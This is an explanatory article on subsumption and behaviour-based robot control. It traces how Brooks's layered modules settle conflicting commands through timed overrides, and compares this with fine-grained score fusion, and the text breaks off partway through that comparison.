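# Subsumption and behaviour-based control: how layered reactive modules settle conflicting commands, and whether the agent's overall goals can be predicted from them

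## Robots built from behaviours instead of plans

In behaviour-based control, a robot runs many small programs at once, each turning sensor readings into motor commands for one task, such as avoiding obstacles. No central program plans what the robot as a whole will do. The best-known design is the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). It arranges the programs in layers, and a higher layer takes control by overriding signals inside the layers below it.

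The small programs often issue conflicting commands. One may command a left turn while another commands a halt, and the robot has only one set of wheels. Some rule has to resolve each conflict, and the robot's visible behaviour is the result of these resolutions over time. So even someone who has all the programs and the wiring diagram won't find a line of code that specifies what the robot will pursue. Working that out from the parts is sometimes possible, but harder than it looks.

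### Sense, plan, act

Before 1986 most researchers built mobile robots using a design called sense-plan-act, which Gat describes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* as three programs in a row. The first turns raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world. The second, the planner, uses that model and a goal to produce a plan. The third carries out the plan. Information flows one way, from sensors to wheels. Until about 1985 researchers worked almost entirely on modelling and planning, because carrying out a finished plan looked easy.

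An observer can easily predict what a robot of this sort will try to do, because its goal is an input. The operator of the Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, began each run by entering a destination, such as 50 metres ahead and 20 to the right. The destination was known from the start, even if the Cart failed to reach it.

The Cart also shows the drawbacks of the design. A laboratory memo of August 1972 (SAILDART, 1972) describes a cycle of looking, thinking and moving, in which the cart drove blindly for one to twenty feet at the end of each cycle. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes the later version. At each stop the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. One routine picked out about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, another looked for the same patches in the other eight, and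 the program calculated the distance to each patch from how far it shifted between pictures. The program then treated the obstacles as circles on the floor, searched for a short path between them, rolled the Cart about a metre along that path, and started again.

The Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre and about five hours to complete a 20-metre course. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes an outdoor run in which shadows shifted by up to half a metre between the Cart's moves. Shadow edges have high contrast, so the program tended to choose them as landmarks and was then measuring the Cart's position against moving points. Its position estimate drifted until the map held the same obstacles twice and showed a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to wipe the map, and the Cart drove into a cardboard icosahedron.

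Sense-plan-act was only partly to blame for that. Moravec traced most of the trouble to weak picture matching, said that part of it was in retrospect a trivial bug, and ran everything on a computer he shared with other users. A faster machine would have helped a lot. But Gat identifies two faults in the design itself. The world can change while the planner is still working, so the plan is out of date by the time it is ready. A step can also turn out differently from what the plan assumed, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps in the wrong setting, which can leave a researcher chasing it to reach its emergency stop button.

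### Cutting the problem by task

Brooks (1985), in *A Mobile Robot Project*, imagined a home robot that a family could buy at Sears, unpack and leave to do the housework. It would have to work in rooms its designers had never seen, cope when things moved, avoid hurting the family dog, and recharge itself regularly whatever its owner told it to do. Existing control systems fell far short of this. Brooks compared them to diamonds, which a single flaw ruins, and animal brains to balls of mud, which are still balls of mud after losing a lump.

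His remedy was to change the direction of the cut. Sense-plan-act slices a control system by function, and an engineer must build some version of every slice before the robot can run at all. Brooks sliced it by task. Each slice connects sensors to motors and adds something the robot can do. The 1986 paper orders the tasks as eight "levels of competence":

- Level 0: avoid touching anything, whether it moves or stands still.
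- Level 1: wander about without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
- Level 3: map the surroundings and plan routes through them.
- Level 4: notice when the surroundings change.
- Level 5: recognise particular objects and do tasks with them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that alter the world.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and adjust plans to suit.

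When Brooks published, he had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2, so most of the list was still a plan for research. The method of construction mattered more than the list. The engineer builds level 0 as a complete controller, debugs it thoroughly, and never alters it again. The next layer can read signals inside the first and replace them with its own, through two kinds of override called suppression and inhibition. The lower layer keeps computing throughout, so if the upper layer produces nothing in time, the lower one still drives the robot, but with simpler behaviour.

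The robot was about 17 inches across, with a ring of twelve sonars. Under level 0, it moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Level 1 gave it a new random heading about every ten seconds. With level 2, it headed for the most distant point its sonars could find and reached it, detouring around people who walked in front of it. Level 0 dealt with moving obstacles, which robot projects of the time usually put off until later. Its only map was a simple chart of the obstacles around the robot, which one module made from the sonar readings. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) summed up the principle as "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that checks its surroundings often enough does not have to rely on an old picture of them.

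The early results impressed people, but progress then slowed. Gat considers the high point to be Herbert, an MIT robot that wandered around offices collecting soda cans, and adds that no record exists of Herbert completing the job without a fault. Gat had built a competing design, though he concedes that Herbert attempted a much harder task than its more reliable rivals. Allgeuer and Behnke (2018), in *Hierarchical and State-based Architectures for Robot Behavior Planning and Control*, also judge that subsumption was difficult to adapt to more complex systems. Many engineers put a planner back on top of the reactive modules, with a sequencer between them. *SharedKV-BT* (2026) lists subsumption alongside these three-layer designs and behaviour trees, a later way of organising robot skills. The practice of running several behaviours side by side and settling their conflicts by rule outlived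 the original wiring.

### The vocabulary, on a vacuum cleaner

A *behaviour* is a control module that turns sensor readings into commands for one task. On a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, one behaviour reads the downward-facing sensors and backs the machine away from the top of the stairs. The word is ambiguous because many roboticists, including Allgeuer and Behnke, also use it for what the robot visibly does. Gat distinguishes the two by writing "Behavior" for the code and "behavior" for the motion it produces. It is simplest to use the word only for the module and to describe the motion in other terms.

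A *layer* is a group of modules that adds one competence to a robot that already works without them. For example, if the cleaner already backs away from stairs and furniture, and an engineer adds modules that make it follow walls, those modules form a layer. If the engineer removes them, the cleaner stops following walls but still stays off the stairs.

Brooks built his modules as *finite state machines*. A finite state machine is in exactly one of a fixed list of states at a time, and rules for each state determine which event leads to which next state. A robot cleaner's docking module might have the states "searching for the dock", "lining up", "driving on" and "charging". If it lost the dock's signal while lining up, it would return to searching. Brooks also gave each machine a few stored variables and timers. Sixteen states were more than enough for every module he had written.

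*Arbitration* is any rule that determines which command the robot carries out when behaviours disagree. Suppose the cleaner's wall-following module commands "forward" just as the stair module commands "reverse". Under a *winner-take-all* rule, only one behaviour's command reaches the motors, in this case "reverse". *Command fusion* combines the preferences of several behaviours into one command. Suppose the cleaner is driving towards a dirty patch with a chair leg slightly to its left. One module rates straight ahead highest, another rates a sharp right highest, and the wheels receive a shallow right turn.

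As Brooks describes it, Allen, the first of the MIT robots, fused two preferences inside one layer and used winner-take-all between layers. Its wandering layer added two vectors, a random heading and the push away from nearby obstacles, and the sum then overrode the plain avoidance command from the layer below. Knowing that a robot uses subsumption is therefore not enough to tell how it resolves a particular conflict.

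### Where engineers use it now

Uncrewed boats are the clearest current case. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues write in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution* (2026) that teams of such boats typically balance their objectives by behaviour-based control, and they tested their own version on up to eight real vessels in a mock rescue of swimmers. The controller that Benjamin teaches at MIT, in *Intro to the IvP Helm and Behaviors* (2026), uses command fusion. Each behaviour scores the possible headings and speeds, and a solver finds the best combined choice, for instance when progress towards a waypoint conflicts with avoiding a collision. The controller needs little hardware, and the boats in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) ran it four times a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Indoors, iRobot's *Reflexes*, a technical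 page for the company's Create 3 robot, describes the responses to bumps, cliffs and dropped wheels as high-priority behaviours that briefly override any user command. ROS, an open-source robot software project, hosts an index of iRobot's code that lists separate classes for docking, wall following and reflexes, along with a file for a behaviour scheduler. In the Create 3 the most basic behaviours override the more advanced ones, whereas Brooks let higher layers override lower ones.

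### Three things called a goal

A robot vacuum cleaner's goal can be correctly described in three ways. The designer's goal is an intention, such as clean floors, and it may appear nowhere in the code. A behaviour's goal is the condition that one module's commands tend to bring about. For the wall-following module, this is a fixed gap between the bumper and the skirting board. The observer's goal is a summary of what the whole robot does, so an owner who has watched it circle the same table leg for ten minutes might reasonably say that the table leg is its goal. Such a summary is only as good as the range of situations the observer has watched.

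Gonzalez and colleagues list their rescue boats' mission objectives separately from the behavioural objectives, and the two can differ. One mission objective is that boats should not collide. The behaviour that serves it gives high scores to actions that fit the maritime right-of-way rules, but a river current can push two boats into each other even when both are following the rules. The team therefore added a separate safety filter that overrides the chosen action when a collision is imminent.

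Squirt, a 50-gram robot that Brooks describes, had two layers. The lower layer drove it in spirals until its light sensor registered darkness, then stopped it. The upper layer waited for a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, then sent the robot in a straight line towards where the noise had come from. When that run timed out, the lower layer took over again and looked for the nearest dark spot. Over time, Squirt ended up near wherever people were busy. An observer would say that it sought out company while staying hidden, though none of its modules works towards being near people. Brooks regarded this as the attraction of the method, but admitted that a designer can only expect useful overall behaviour to emerge, and cannot prove in advance that it will.

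Brooks's first robot shows how easily we can go wrong in predicting what a whole robot will pursue (the third sense of "goal") from what each behaviour works towards (the second sense). At level 0, a module called Runaway turned the robot away whenever the combined push from nearby obstacles became significant. An observer would have said that the robot sought open space, and Brooks himself wrote that it sat there "contented". Two people could also herd it through doorways, and an observer who had seen only that would have called it obedient. When Brooks added level 1, the robot no longer stayed in open spaces, although no level 0 module had changed. According to the 1986 paper, each level of competence includes the earlier ones. This is true of the designer's specification, since the robot still avoided contact, but not of the goal an observer would have named.

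Predicting the robot's overall goal therefore takes more than knowledge of its modules. The observer must also know which command wins, or what the fused command will be, in each situation the robot can meet. They must know which of those situations it will meet, too, and that depends partly on where its own commands take it. For example, in a house with no sudden noises, Squirt would stop in the first dark corner and stay there. Learning about the surroundings usually takes observation or experiment. In a subsumption robot, wires and timers determine which command wins, so a person can work that out on paper.

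## Working out which command wins in a subsumption network

The control network of Brooks's first robot is small enough to trace by hand, with eight modules and one override when two layers are running. But whether the module that moves the robot away from obstacles can still do so once the robot starts wandering depends on one number, and Brooks published two different values for it.

They appear in two documents titled *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, and a proper trace needs both. The journal article of March 1986 describes tests on the real robot but prints the code of only one module. The laboratory memo of September 1985 reports only simulations, because the robot was not ready, but it prints the code of every module and gives a time for every override.

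### What a module does with a message

Each input line of a module ends in a buffer that holds one message. A new message overwrites the old one, even if the module has not read it, and the sender gets no acknowledgement. Brooks says the wires lose messages "quite often". The modules run at their own pace and share no memory, so one module can affect another only by sending a signal along a wire.

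A module's finite state machine has four kinds of state. An output state computes a message and sends it. A side-effect state changes one of the module's stored variables. A conditional dispatch tests a condition and selects one of two next states. An event dispatch waits until a particular message or combination of messages arrives, or until a delay runs out. Every module also has a reset line, and a signal on that line returns the module to its starting state, called NIL.

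The waiting states need the most care in a trace. Each input line has a flag that shows whether a message has arrived since the module last finished waiting. The Avoid module, for example, waits until it has both a new force (the combined push from nearby obstacles) and a new heading. Forces arrive about once a second and headings about once every ten seconds. When a heading arrives, the force flag is already set, so Avoid runs at once with the latest force in its buffer. It then has to wait for another heading, so it runs only about once every ten seconds, however much the force changes in between.

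### The two overrides

Inhibition acts on a module's output. A wire from another module connects there, and any signal on that wire blocks the output for a fixed time. Suppression acts on a module's input. It also blocks the usual messages for a fixed time, but it delivers the overriding message in their place. The designer sets the time separately for each override. Neither mechanism stores the commands it blocks, and the module that sent a blocked command carries on as if it had arrived.

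If two suppressing wires end at the same input, Brooks combines them with a logical OR, so either one can deliver a message and neither has priority over the other.

He is less clear about what happens when a second overriding signal arrives before the first has run out. He writes that any signal blocks the line for the set time, which suggests that the clock restarts. Simpson, Jacobsen and Jadud (2006), in *Mobile Robot Control*, rebuilt the mechanism in occam-pi, a concurrent programming language. In their code, a repeated inhibiting signal restarts the clock, but a repeated suppressing signal reaches the module without restarting the clock, so the block ends when the first signal's time is up. Anyone tracing a real network has to find out which rule its code follows.

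### The three layers, wire by wire

Level 0 in the 1986 article has six modules. Sonar makes a chart of obstacles and sends it to Collide and Feelforce. If Collide finds anything dead ahead on the chart, it sends a halt signal to Forward. Feelforce adds up simulated repulsive forces from the obstacles and sends the total to Runaway, which sends commands to Turn. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and passes the command to Forward, which drives the robot ahead.

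Turn and Forward also settle conflicts, without an override. Once Turn accepts a command, it discards all others until Forward signals that the robot has stopped, so the first command to arrive wins until the movement ends. Even when there are no layers above level 0, Runaway cannot redirect a robot that is already moving. Only the halt signal can interrupt a movement, and it has no effect on a robot that is standing still.

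Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produces the random headings. Avoid receives the force through a branch of the wire that feeds Runaway and adds it to Wander's heading. If the resulting movement would take less than a second, Avoid sends nothing. Otherwise it sends Turn a command that suppresses Runaway's.

The level 2 modules work in a cycle:

1. Status reports whether the robot is moving. When it has stood idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits Wander, so that the robot stays put while it looks around. Whenlook also resets Pathplan and Integrate.
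2. Look starts the search for a corridor of free space, throws out poor candidates and passes an acceptable one to Pathplan as an angle and a distance. Brooks meant to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but used the sonars instead because the vision module was unfinished.
3. Pathplan sends headings to Avoid, where they suppress the random ones from Wander. Integrate adds up the robot's movements from the wheel readings, and Pathplan stops when the total is close to the goal.

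Pathplan therefore overrides Wander, and Avoid overrides Runaway. The two overrides affect safety differently because they occur at different points in the network. Pathplan's override comes before the obstacle calculation, so Avoid adjusts a heading along a corridor to avoid a chair, just as it would adjust a random heading. Avoid's override comes after Runaway's calculation and discards the result.

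Gat describes two robots, Tooth and Rocky III, whose higher layers always gave the lower layers input or advice instead of replacing their results. Pathplan does much the same with the mechanisms subsumption provides.

### Avoid against Runaway, second by second

In the 1986 article's line of code for this override, Avoid suppresses the command input of Turn for "20.0", with no unit. In the 1985 memo, the figure is 1.5.

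The unit is almost certainly seconds. Wander's code in the memo contains a delay of 10.0, and according to the text, Wander produces a heading about every ten seconds. The memo also describes an override of 2.0 as lasting two seconds. *The Behavior Language; User's Guide* (Brooks, 1990), the manual for a programming language Brooks developed from subsumption, also gives delays in seconds.

Suppose every movement takes four seconds, the clock restarts with each new signal, and a person walks up to the robot 16 seconds after someone switches it on.

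| Time | Event | Override of 1.5 seconds | Override of 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Wander sends a heading and Avoid sends a command to Turn | Blocks Runaway until 11.5 s | Blocks Runaway until 30 s |
| 10 to 14 s | The robot turns and rolls | Turn discards other commands | Turn discards other commands |
| 16 s | The person comes close and Runaway sends a command | The robot moves away | The command never reaches Turn, and the robot stands still |
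| 20 s | Wander sends another heading and Avoid sends another command | Blocks Runaway until 21.5 s | The robot moves off, steering clear of the person; the override blocks Runaway until 40 s |

With the longer override, each command from Avoid renews the override ten seconds before it would have ended. Runaway keeps sending commands, up to one a second, but none reaches the wheels while the wandering continues. A robot with levels 0 and 1 would then respond to an approaching person later than a robot with level 0 alone.

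If overriding signals arrive every *T* seconds and each one restarts a clock that blocks the lower command for *D* seconds, the command is blocked *D*/*T* of the time when *D* is smaller than *T*, and all of the time otherwise. Here that is 15 per cent for the memo's figure and 100 per cent for the article's.

Simpson and colleagues' suppression rule would barely help Runaway. Wander starts each ten-second wait only after sending its heading, so the true interval is slightly more than ten seconds. If it were 10.2 seconds, Runaway would have an opening of 0.4 seconds in every 20.4. Runaway sends at most one command a second, so it would miss many of those openings.

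All this fits badly with what Brooks reports. Under level 1, the real robot tended to overshoot a little, into places "where the Runaway module reacts". In level 2, he has Whenlook reset the module that tracks distance so that the robot can still work out how far it has moved if Runaway pushes it while it is looking for a corridor. He evidently expected Runaway's commands to get through at least some of the time.

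Perhaps the robot ran with a time much closer to 1.5 seconds, and the 20.0 was a late change or just an example of the notation. Or perhaps "reacts" means only that Runaway produced commands, which it would do even if Turn never received them. The first explanation seems more likely, since Brooks was describing how the robot moved, but he published no message log that would settle the question. A simple test would have been to walk up to the robot just after it stopped and see whether it backed off within a second or waited for its next heading.

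### What kept the robot from hitting things

Brooks reports that the robot ran for several hours without touching anything, fixed or moving, though the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". This doesn't help us choose between 1.5 and 20 seconds, because people who walk slowly around a robot will mostly avoid it themselves. The run does show that the robot could wander without driving into walls, but the robot could have done that even with Runaway completely cut off.

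One reason is that Avoid repeats most of Runaway's work. Both modules take the force that Feelforce computes and turn it into a movement away from obstacles. The other reason is that level 1 has no wire to the halt signal, so Collide can still stop a movement whichever module ordered it.

Neither of these comes from layering itself. Suppose Brooks had left out Avoid and wired Wander straight to Turn, with the same 20-second suppression. Level 0 would still be complete and running, but the robot would set off in random directions, towards walls as readily as away from them, and only the halt signal would prevent a crash. If Wander also inhibited the halt signal, nothing would prevent a crash. Brooks's rules for overrides allow all of these designs.

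Repeating a calculation in a higher layer creates redundant code. *Experiences with the subsumption architecture*, a study based on a simulator called the Subsumption Architecture Tool, lists this redundancy among the problems that came up in building sample layers. Here the copy is also incomplete, because Runaway can respond every second but Avoid has to wait for a heading. Avoid therefore takes obstacles into account when the robot sets off but cannot make a standing robot get out of someone's way.

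The two modules also have different thresholds. In the memo's code, Runaway acts only on a force of 3.0 or more, while Avoid acts on a combined force of 1.0 or more. Retuning one threshold without the other would change which module responds to a nearby wall.

### "Need never be changed"

Brooks wrote that when an engineer adds layers, the initial working system "need never be changed". This is largely true of the code. To add level 1, he ran a branch off one wire and put an override on another, without editing any level 0 module. This was an advantage over sense-plan-act designs, in which changing one stage often forces changes in its neighbours.

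Level 0 was not entirely self-contained, though. In the memo, its motor module has an output, included for level 2, that reports whether the robot is moving. Levels 0 and 1 don't use it. Brooks admitted that he was "not completely happy" about this. Whoever builds the bottom layer has to guess what later layers will need to read, and if the guess is wrong, someone will have to change the finished layer.

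Level 0 also changed between the two documents. The push from an obstacle falls with the fifth power of distance in the memo and with the square in the article. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the push to a thirty-second of its strength in the memo, but only to a quarter in the article. Brooks also split the single motor module into Turn and Forward. He made these changes while moving from a simulator to a real robot, so they don't contradict a claim about adding layers. But Avoid uses the same force as Runaway, so changing the force law in level 0 also changes level 1.

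Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that even small changes to low-level behaviours, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller. Hartley blamed this on upper layers interfering with the internal workings of lower ones. He also objected that control sometimes runs in the wrong direction, because the low level ought to override the high one in some situations.

The claim is wrong about what the robot does, because a module can lose its effect on the wheels even when its code is unchanged. Under the 20-second override, Runaway would have had almost no effect on them.

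Brooks argues that the lower layers serve as a fallback because a higher layer can suppress a lower one only by supplying replacement data. This holds when the higher layer has not yet sent anything, but if it sends a single command and then fails, that command keeps blocking the lower layer until the command expires. A higher layer can also block a lower one through inhibition, which supplies no replacement data.

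### Listing the overrides

To check a subsumption network, an engineer needs to go through its overrides one at a time and write down what triggers each one, what it blocks, how long it lasts and whether a repeated signal restarts its timer. The memo's version of level 2 is a better exercise than the article's because it interferes with the lower layers much more. It contains two modules that Brooks later dropped. Grabber stops the robot and takes control of the motors when a new goal arrives. Straighten turns the robot to face the right way at the end of a journey.

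| Overriding module | When it sends the signal | What the signal blocks | Kind | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | New force and heading, with a large enough sum | Other commands to the motor module | Suppression | 1.5 |
| Grabber | New goal, repeated until the robot stops | Wander's headings | Inhibition | 2.0 |
| Grabber | Same signal | Avoid's commands | Inhibition | 0.25 |
| Grabber | Same signal | Runaway's commands | Inhibition | 2.0 |
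| Grabber | Same signal | Collide's halt signal | Suppression | 0.5 |
| Pathplan | New goal, then after each movement until close to it | Wander's headings to Avoid | Suppression | 15.0 |
| Straighten | Robot near its goal but facing the wrong way | Collide's halt signal | Inhibition | 2.5 |
| Straighten | Same occasion | Other commands to the motor module | Suppression | 1.5 |

The engineer next picks out the commands that keep the robot safe, here Runaway's commands and Collide's halt signal, and finds every row where they can be blocked. For each of those rows, the engineer asks what else would protect the robot while the command is blocked.

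Three modules can block Runaway. Avoid sends a command that already takes obstacles into account, which is a reasonable substitute for Runaway's. Grabber provides no substitute, and Brooks noted that for "a brief two seconds" the robot could not avoid approaching objects. The block can last longer, because each signal from Grabber blocks Runaway for two seconds and Grabber repeats the signal every quarter of a second until the robot stops. If stopping takes one second, the last signal goes out at 0.75 seconds and the block lasts until 2.75 seconds. Straighten provides no substitute either, but it blocks Runaway for only a second and a half.

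Two modules can block the halt signal. One is Grabber, which suppresses it by substituting its own message. This override is harmless because the motor module receives Grabber's message on its halt line and still stops the robot.

Brooks had Straighten block the halt signal because a robot that is turning on the spot can't run into anything ahead of it, while Collide might raise a false alarm as the robot swings past an obstacle. This reasoning applies only during the turn, but the block lasts 2.5 seconds however long the turn takes. Straighten controls the motor commands for only 1.5 seconds. If the robot finishes a small turn quickly, then for about one second Runaway or Avoid can start it rolling forward with the halt signal still blocked.

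The danger was probably slight, since both modules steer away from obstacles. Brooks also said the block was not strictly necessary and only made the turn smoother. Still, the gap can be seen only by comparing the two times, because neither looks wrong alone.

Inputs with more than one suppressing wire need a separate check. Avoid and Straighten both suppress commands to the motor module, and the OR rule gives neither of them priority. If both send commands at about the same time, the result depends on which one arrives first and whether the robot has begun to move. Resets also need checking, because they can change the robot's course without overriding a command. In the 1986 design, for example, Pathplan abandons its current goal when Whenlook resets it.

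There can be a good reason to block a safety command. Simpson and colleagues gave their robot a module that orders a stop when the laser detects anything closer than 20 centimetres. They describe it as a protective reflex that acts whatever else the robot is doing, but in their wiring another module can suppress it. That module orders the robot to pivot backwards when something appears within 75 centimetres ahead, and this order blocks the stop command. Without the block, a robot too close to a wall would keep receiving the stop command while trying to back away.

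But the laser faces forward, so at this level nothing checks the space behind the robot as it reverses. The team handled this with a second layer, which reads the rear sonars and sends the robot forward if there is too little room. A list of overrides would have shown where this protection was needed, but working out what kind would also have required knowing which way the laser pointed.

### How the rules changed

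By 1989 Brooks had given up long overrides triggered by a single message. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a six-legged robot with 57 small state machines, each with a clock that ticked about every 0.04 seconds. An override lasted two ticks, so a module had to keep sending messages to keep control. Brooks credits this better approach to his colleague Jonathan Connell.

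Under this rule, one command from Avoid would block Runaway for 0.08 seconds instead of 20. To block it for 20 seconds, Avoid would have to send at least 250 messages. Tracing which command wins becomes much easier, because the only overrides in force are those from modules that have sent a message in the last tenth of a second. A module that fails and goes silent also loses control almost at once, which makes Brooks's argument about falling back on the lower layers far more convincing.

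A module can still block a signal for a long time by continuing to send. On the walking robot, a machine called prowl blocks the leg-lifting signals except for a short while after the infrared sensors detect movement. The robot therefore stands still until someone walks past, even though the machine that generates its steps never stops running.

The 1989 design also introduced a third way to join two wires, called defaulting. It works like suppression with the priority reversed, so messages on the new wire get through only when the original wire carries none. With defaulting, an engineer can add a module on top of an existing one without letting the new module override it. This partly addresses Hartley's complaint that the low level should sometimes win.

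The Behavior Language of 1990 kept all three rules and the two-tick limit but added a way to switch whole behaviours on and off. Each behaviour has an activation level, which the program recalculates about 25 times a second. The behaviour becomes active when the level reaches a threshold and any precondition holds, and by default it stays active for two seconds after that. The programmer also chooses whether each process in an inactive behaviour carries on as normal, keeps computing with its outputs blocked, or stops. In a program that uses the last option, the lower layers no longer always keep running.

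In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, Brooks tied the activation levels on Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors, to a rough imitation of animal hormones. The levels depended on a few numbers between 0 and 15, with labels such as "drowsiness" and "panic". Any process could raise these numbers, and by default they fell by one unit every twelve seconds. After Attila had walked over rough ground, for instance, a touch on its whisker was much more likely to set off a "fearful" response than the same touch on smooth ground.

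This affects working out which command wins more than the shorter timers do. A number that starts at 15 takes three minutes to fall to zero, so the wiring and current sensor readings are no longer enough to show which command wins, and the trace has to include the robot's last few minutes. Brooks expected designers to use only a few hormones, because their interactions would otherwise become unwieldy.

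## Finding what an override throws away: the fine-grained alternative

In Brooks's first robot, Avoid had to repeat most of Runaway's calculation because Runaway's output was a single command. That command showed which way Runaway would have turned the robot, but not which other turns were nearly as good or which ones led into a wall.

Rosenblatt and Payton (1989), in *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control*, kept Brooks's idea of building a robot in successive layers of competence. But they considered it a basic limitation of his design that behaviours can't access the information inside other behaviours. They proposed breaking each behaviour into many tiny units whose values any later behaviour could read, and combining scores for commands instead of letting one command override another.

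### What a single command leaves out

Kaminka's university lecture slides, *Command and Behavior Fusion*, illustrate the problem with two behaviours that choose a heading. For obstacle avoidance, anything from 20 to 160 degrees is acceptable and 90 is best. For goal seeking, anything from -30 to 30 degrees is acceptable and 0 is best. A heading between 20 and 30 degrees would suit both, but each behaviour outputs only its best heading, and an override picks one of the two. If obstacle avoidance has priority, the robot heads off at 90 degrees, well away from the goal. If goal seeking has priority, it heads off at 0 degrees, too close to the obstacle.

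An engineer can get round this by putting an obstacle check inside the goal-seeking behaviour but, as Kaminka points out, the higher behaviour then has to contain the lower one's reasoning. Brooks's Avoid module is a real example. Luckily for Brooks, the force it needed was already available on a wire. If Runaway had computed the force internally, he would have had to compute it again or modify a finished layer.

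The complaint is partly unfair to subsumption. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, a doctoral thesis on how animals and robots choose what to do next, argues that subsumption is a technique for wiring up a controller, and that engineers could use it to implement many different rules for choosing. A message can contain more than one command, and Brooks's sonar module sent out a whole chart. Still, suppression can only replace one message with another. If two modules each sent a full table of scores, an override would discard one of the tables. To add the scores together, the engineer would need an extra module that reads both tables, which would bring the system close to Rosenblatt and Payton's design.

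### Small nodes and a late choice

The basic unit of the fine-grained alternative is a node, which resembles an artificial neuron. It takes in numbers from sensors or other nodes, multiplies each by a weight, applies some function to the results and sends out one number, called its activation. It does nothing else, so its role in the robot depends entirely on what it connects to. It has none of the timers, waiting states and stored variables that make Brooks's modules hard to trace.

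Tyrrell describes how a network of such nodes arrives at a command:

1. Sensor readings activate the top nodes, which stand for broad tasks such as finding food or avoiding hazards.
2. Each node sends a number to the nodes below it. A positive number counts in favour of the lower node and a negative one counts against it.
3. Each lower node combines the numbers it receives and sends its own numbers further down. Nodes on the same level don't switch each other off.
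4. The bottom level has one node for each possible action. The robot carries out the action with the highest activation.

Tyrrell calls this a *free-flow hierarchy*. He contrasts it with earlier hierarchies proposed by students of animal behaviour, which pick one winner at every level. He illustrates the difference with a prime minister consulting a cabinet. In the earlier hierarchies, the prime minister decides which department has the most pressing problem and adopts the policy that suits it best. In a free-flow hierarchy, every minister rates every policy, and the prime minister adopts the one with the best overall rating.

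Picking a winner early also makes the first decision hard to get right. Suppose an animal is slightly more thirsty than hungry, with food at its feet and no water in sight. The top level's choice between "get food" and "get water" should depend on what is within reach, so almost all the sensor data has to pass through that level. In a free-flow hierarchy, sensor data about food can go straight to the nodes for eating.

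Tyrrell also cites evidence from animals, but it supports only part of the design. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, described geese whose necks trembled violently when someone held out grain, probably because hunger and fear were driving opposing muscles. This suggests that neither drive had shut the other down. But a trembling neck neither reaches for the grain nor pulls back, so the goose seems never to have made the final choice that a free-flow hierarchy makes at the bottom level.

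According to Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Rosenblatt and Payton developed the scheme for robots and first tested it on them. Their published examples cover only parts of a controller. Kaminka describes a part that sets a vehicle's turn and speed. One group of nodes scores the possible paths for safety. A second group uses those scores to rate the possible turns, taking into account the safety of neighbouring paths. The network picks a turn, and the speed nodes then combine that turn with the original path scores.

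This last step needs information that a single command would have left out. If the steering module sent only "turn 10 degrees left", the speed module couldn't distinguish a turn into open ground from a turn into the least bad of several narrow gaps. The network chooses the turn before the speed, so it doesn't leave the whole choice to the end, but this order is useful. Kaminka warns that a robot that combines headings and speeds separately can pair one behaviour's heading with another's speed, which suits neither behaviour.

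In *DAMN*, Rosenblatt (1997) later used a central arbiter to collect votes from whole behaviours and combine the scores.

### An action that no behaviour ranks first

Suppose a delivery robot enters a hall with three doorways. One behaviour scores them by how directly they lead to the destination, and another by how few people are standing in them.

| Doorway | Directness | Few people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
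| Left | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Right | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An override sends the robot through the left or right doorway, depending on which behaviour has priority, whereas adding the behaviours' scores sends it through the middle one. Going through the middle is a *compromise action*, which no single behaviour scores highest but which has the highest total. It can't be predicted from each behaviour's top-scoring action alone.

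The two behaviours don't need exactly equal weight for the middle doorway to win. If we multiply every directness score by a weight *w*, the left doorway scores *w*, the middle 0.7*w* + 0.7, and the right 1.0, so the middle wins as long as *w* is between about 0.43 and 2.33. The result does depend on how good the second choice is, because with equal weights the middle doorway needs more than 0.5 from each behaviour to win.

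In Tyrrell's example of a compromise, an animal has food to the west and a hazard to the north. If it acts only on its most urgent task, avoiding the hazard, it runs south, directly away from it, but if it takes both tasks into account, it goes west. Hunger alone would also have taken it west, so the example illustrates the use of negative scores more than compromise. Avoiding a hazard only rules out some directions, and a behaviour that has to output one command can't express that.

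But a negative score is not a veto, because enough support from elsewhere can outweigh it. Kaminka shows this with scores for four headings:

| Heading | Avoid obstacle | Seek goal | Equal weights | Avoid × 2, seek × 0.5 | Avoid × 0.5, seek × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -20° | -20 | +25 | +5 | -27.5 | **+40** |
| 20° | -10 | +5 | -5 | -17.5 | +5 |
| 30° | +30 | +10 | **+40** | +65 | +35 |
| 160° | +60 | -30 | +30 | **+105** | -30 |

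With equal weights, the robot takes the compromise heading of 30 degrees. The other two columns add a rule that doubles one behaviour's weight and halves the other's, depending on whether an obstacle is close. With an obstacle close, the robot turns to 160 degrees, which scores -30 for reaching the goal. With none close, it heads for -20 degrees, which scores -20 for avoiding obstacles. The same two sets of scores can therefore produce three different headings, so we need the weights to predict which one the robot will take. A designer who wants a veto has to make the negative score so large that no amount of support could cancel it.

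### Why adding up the scores failed

Rosenblatt and Payton let a node combine its inputs with any function and didn't say which to use. Tyrrell had to choose one when he used their ideas to build a complete controller for a simulated animal. The animal had to eat, drink, keep clean, avoid predators, return to its den to sleep, and mate.

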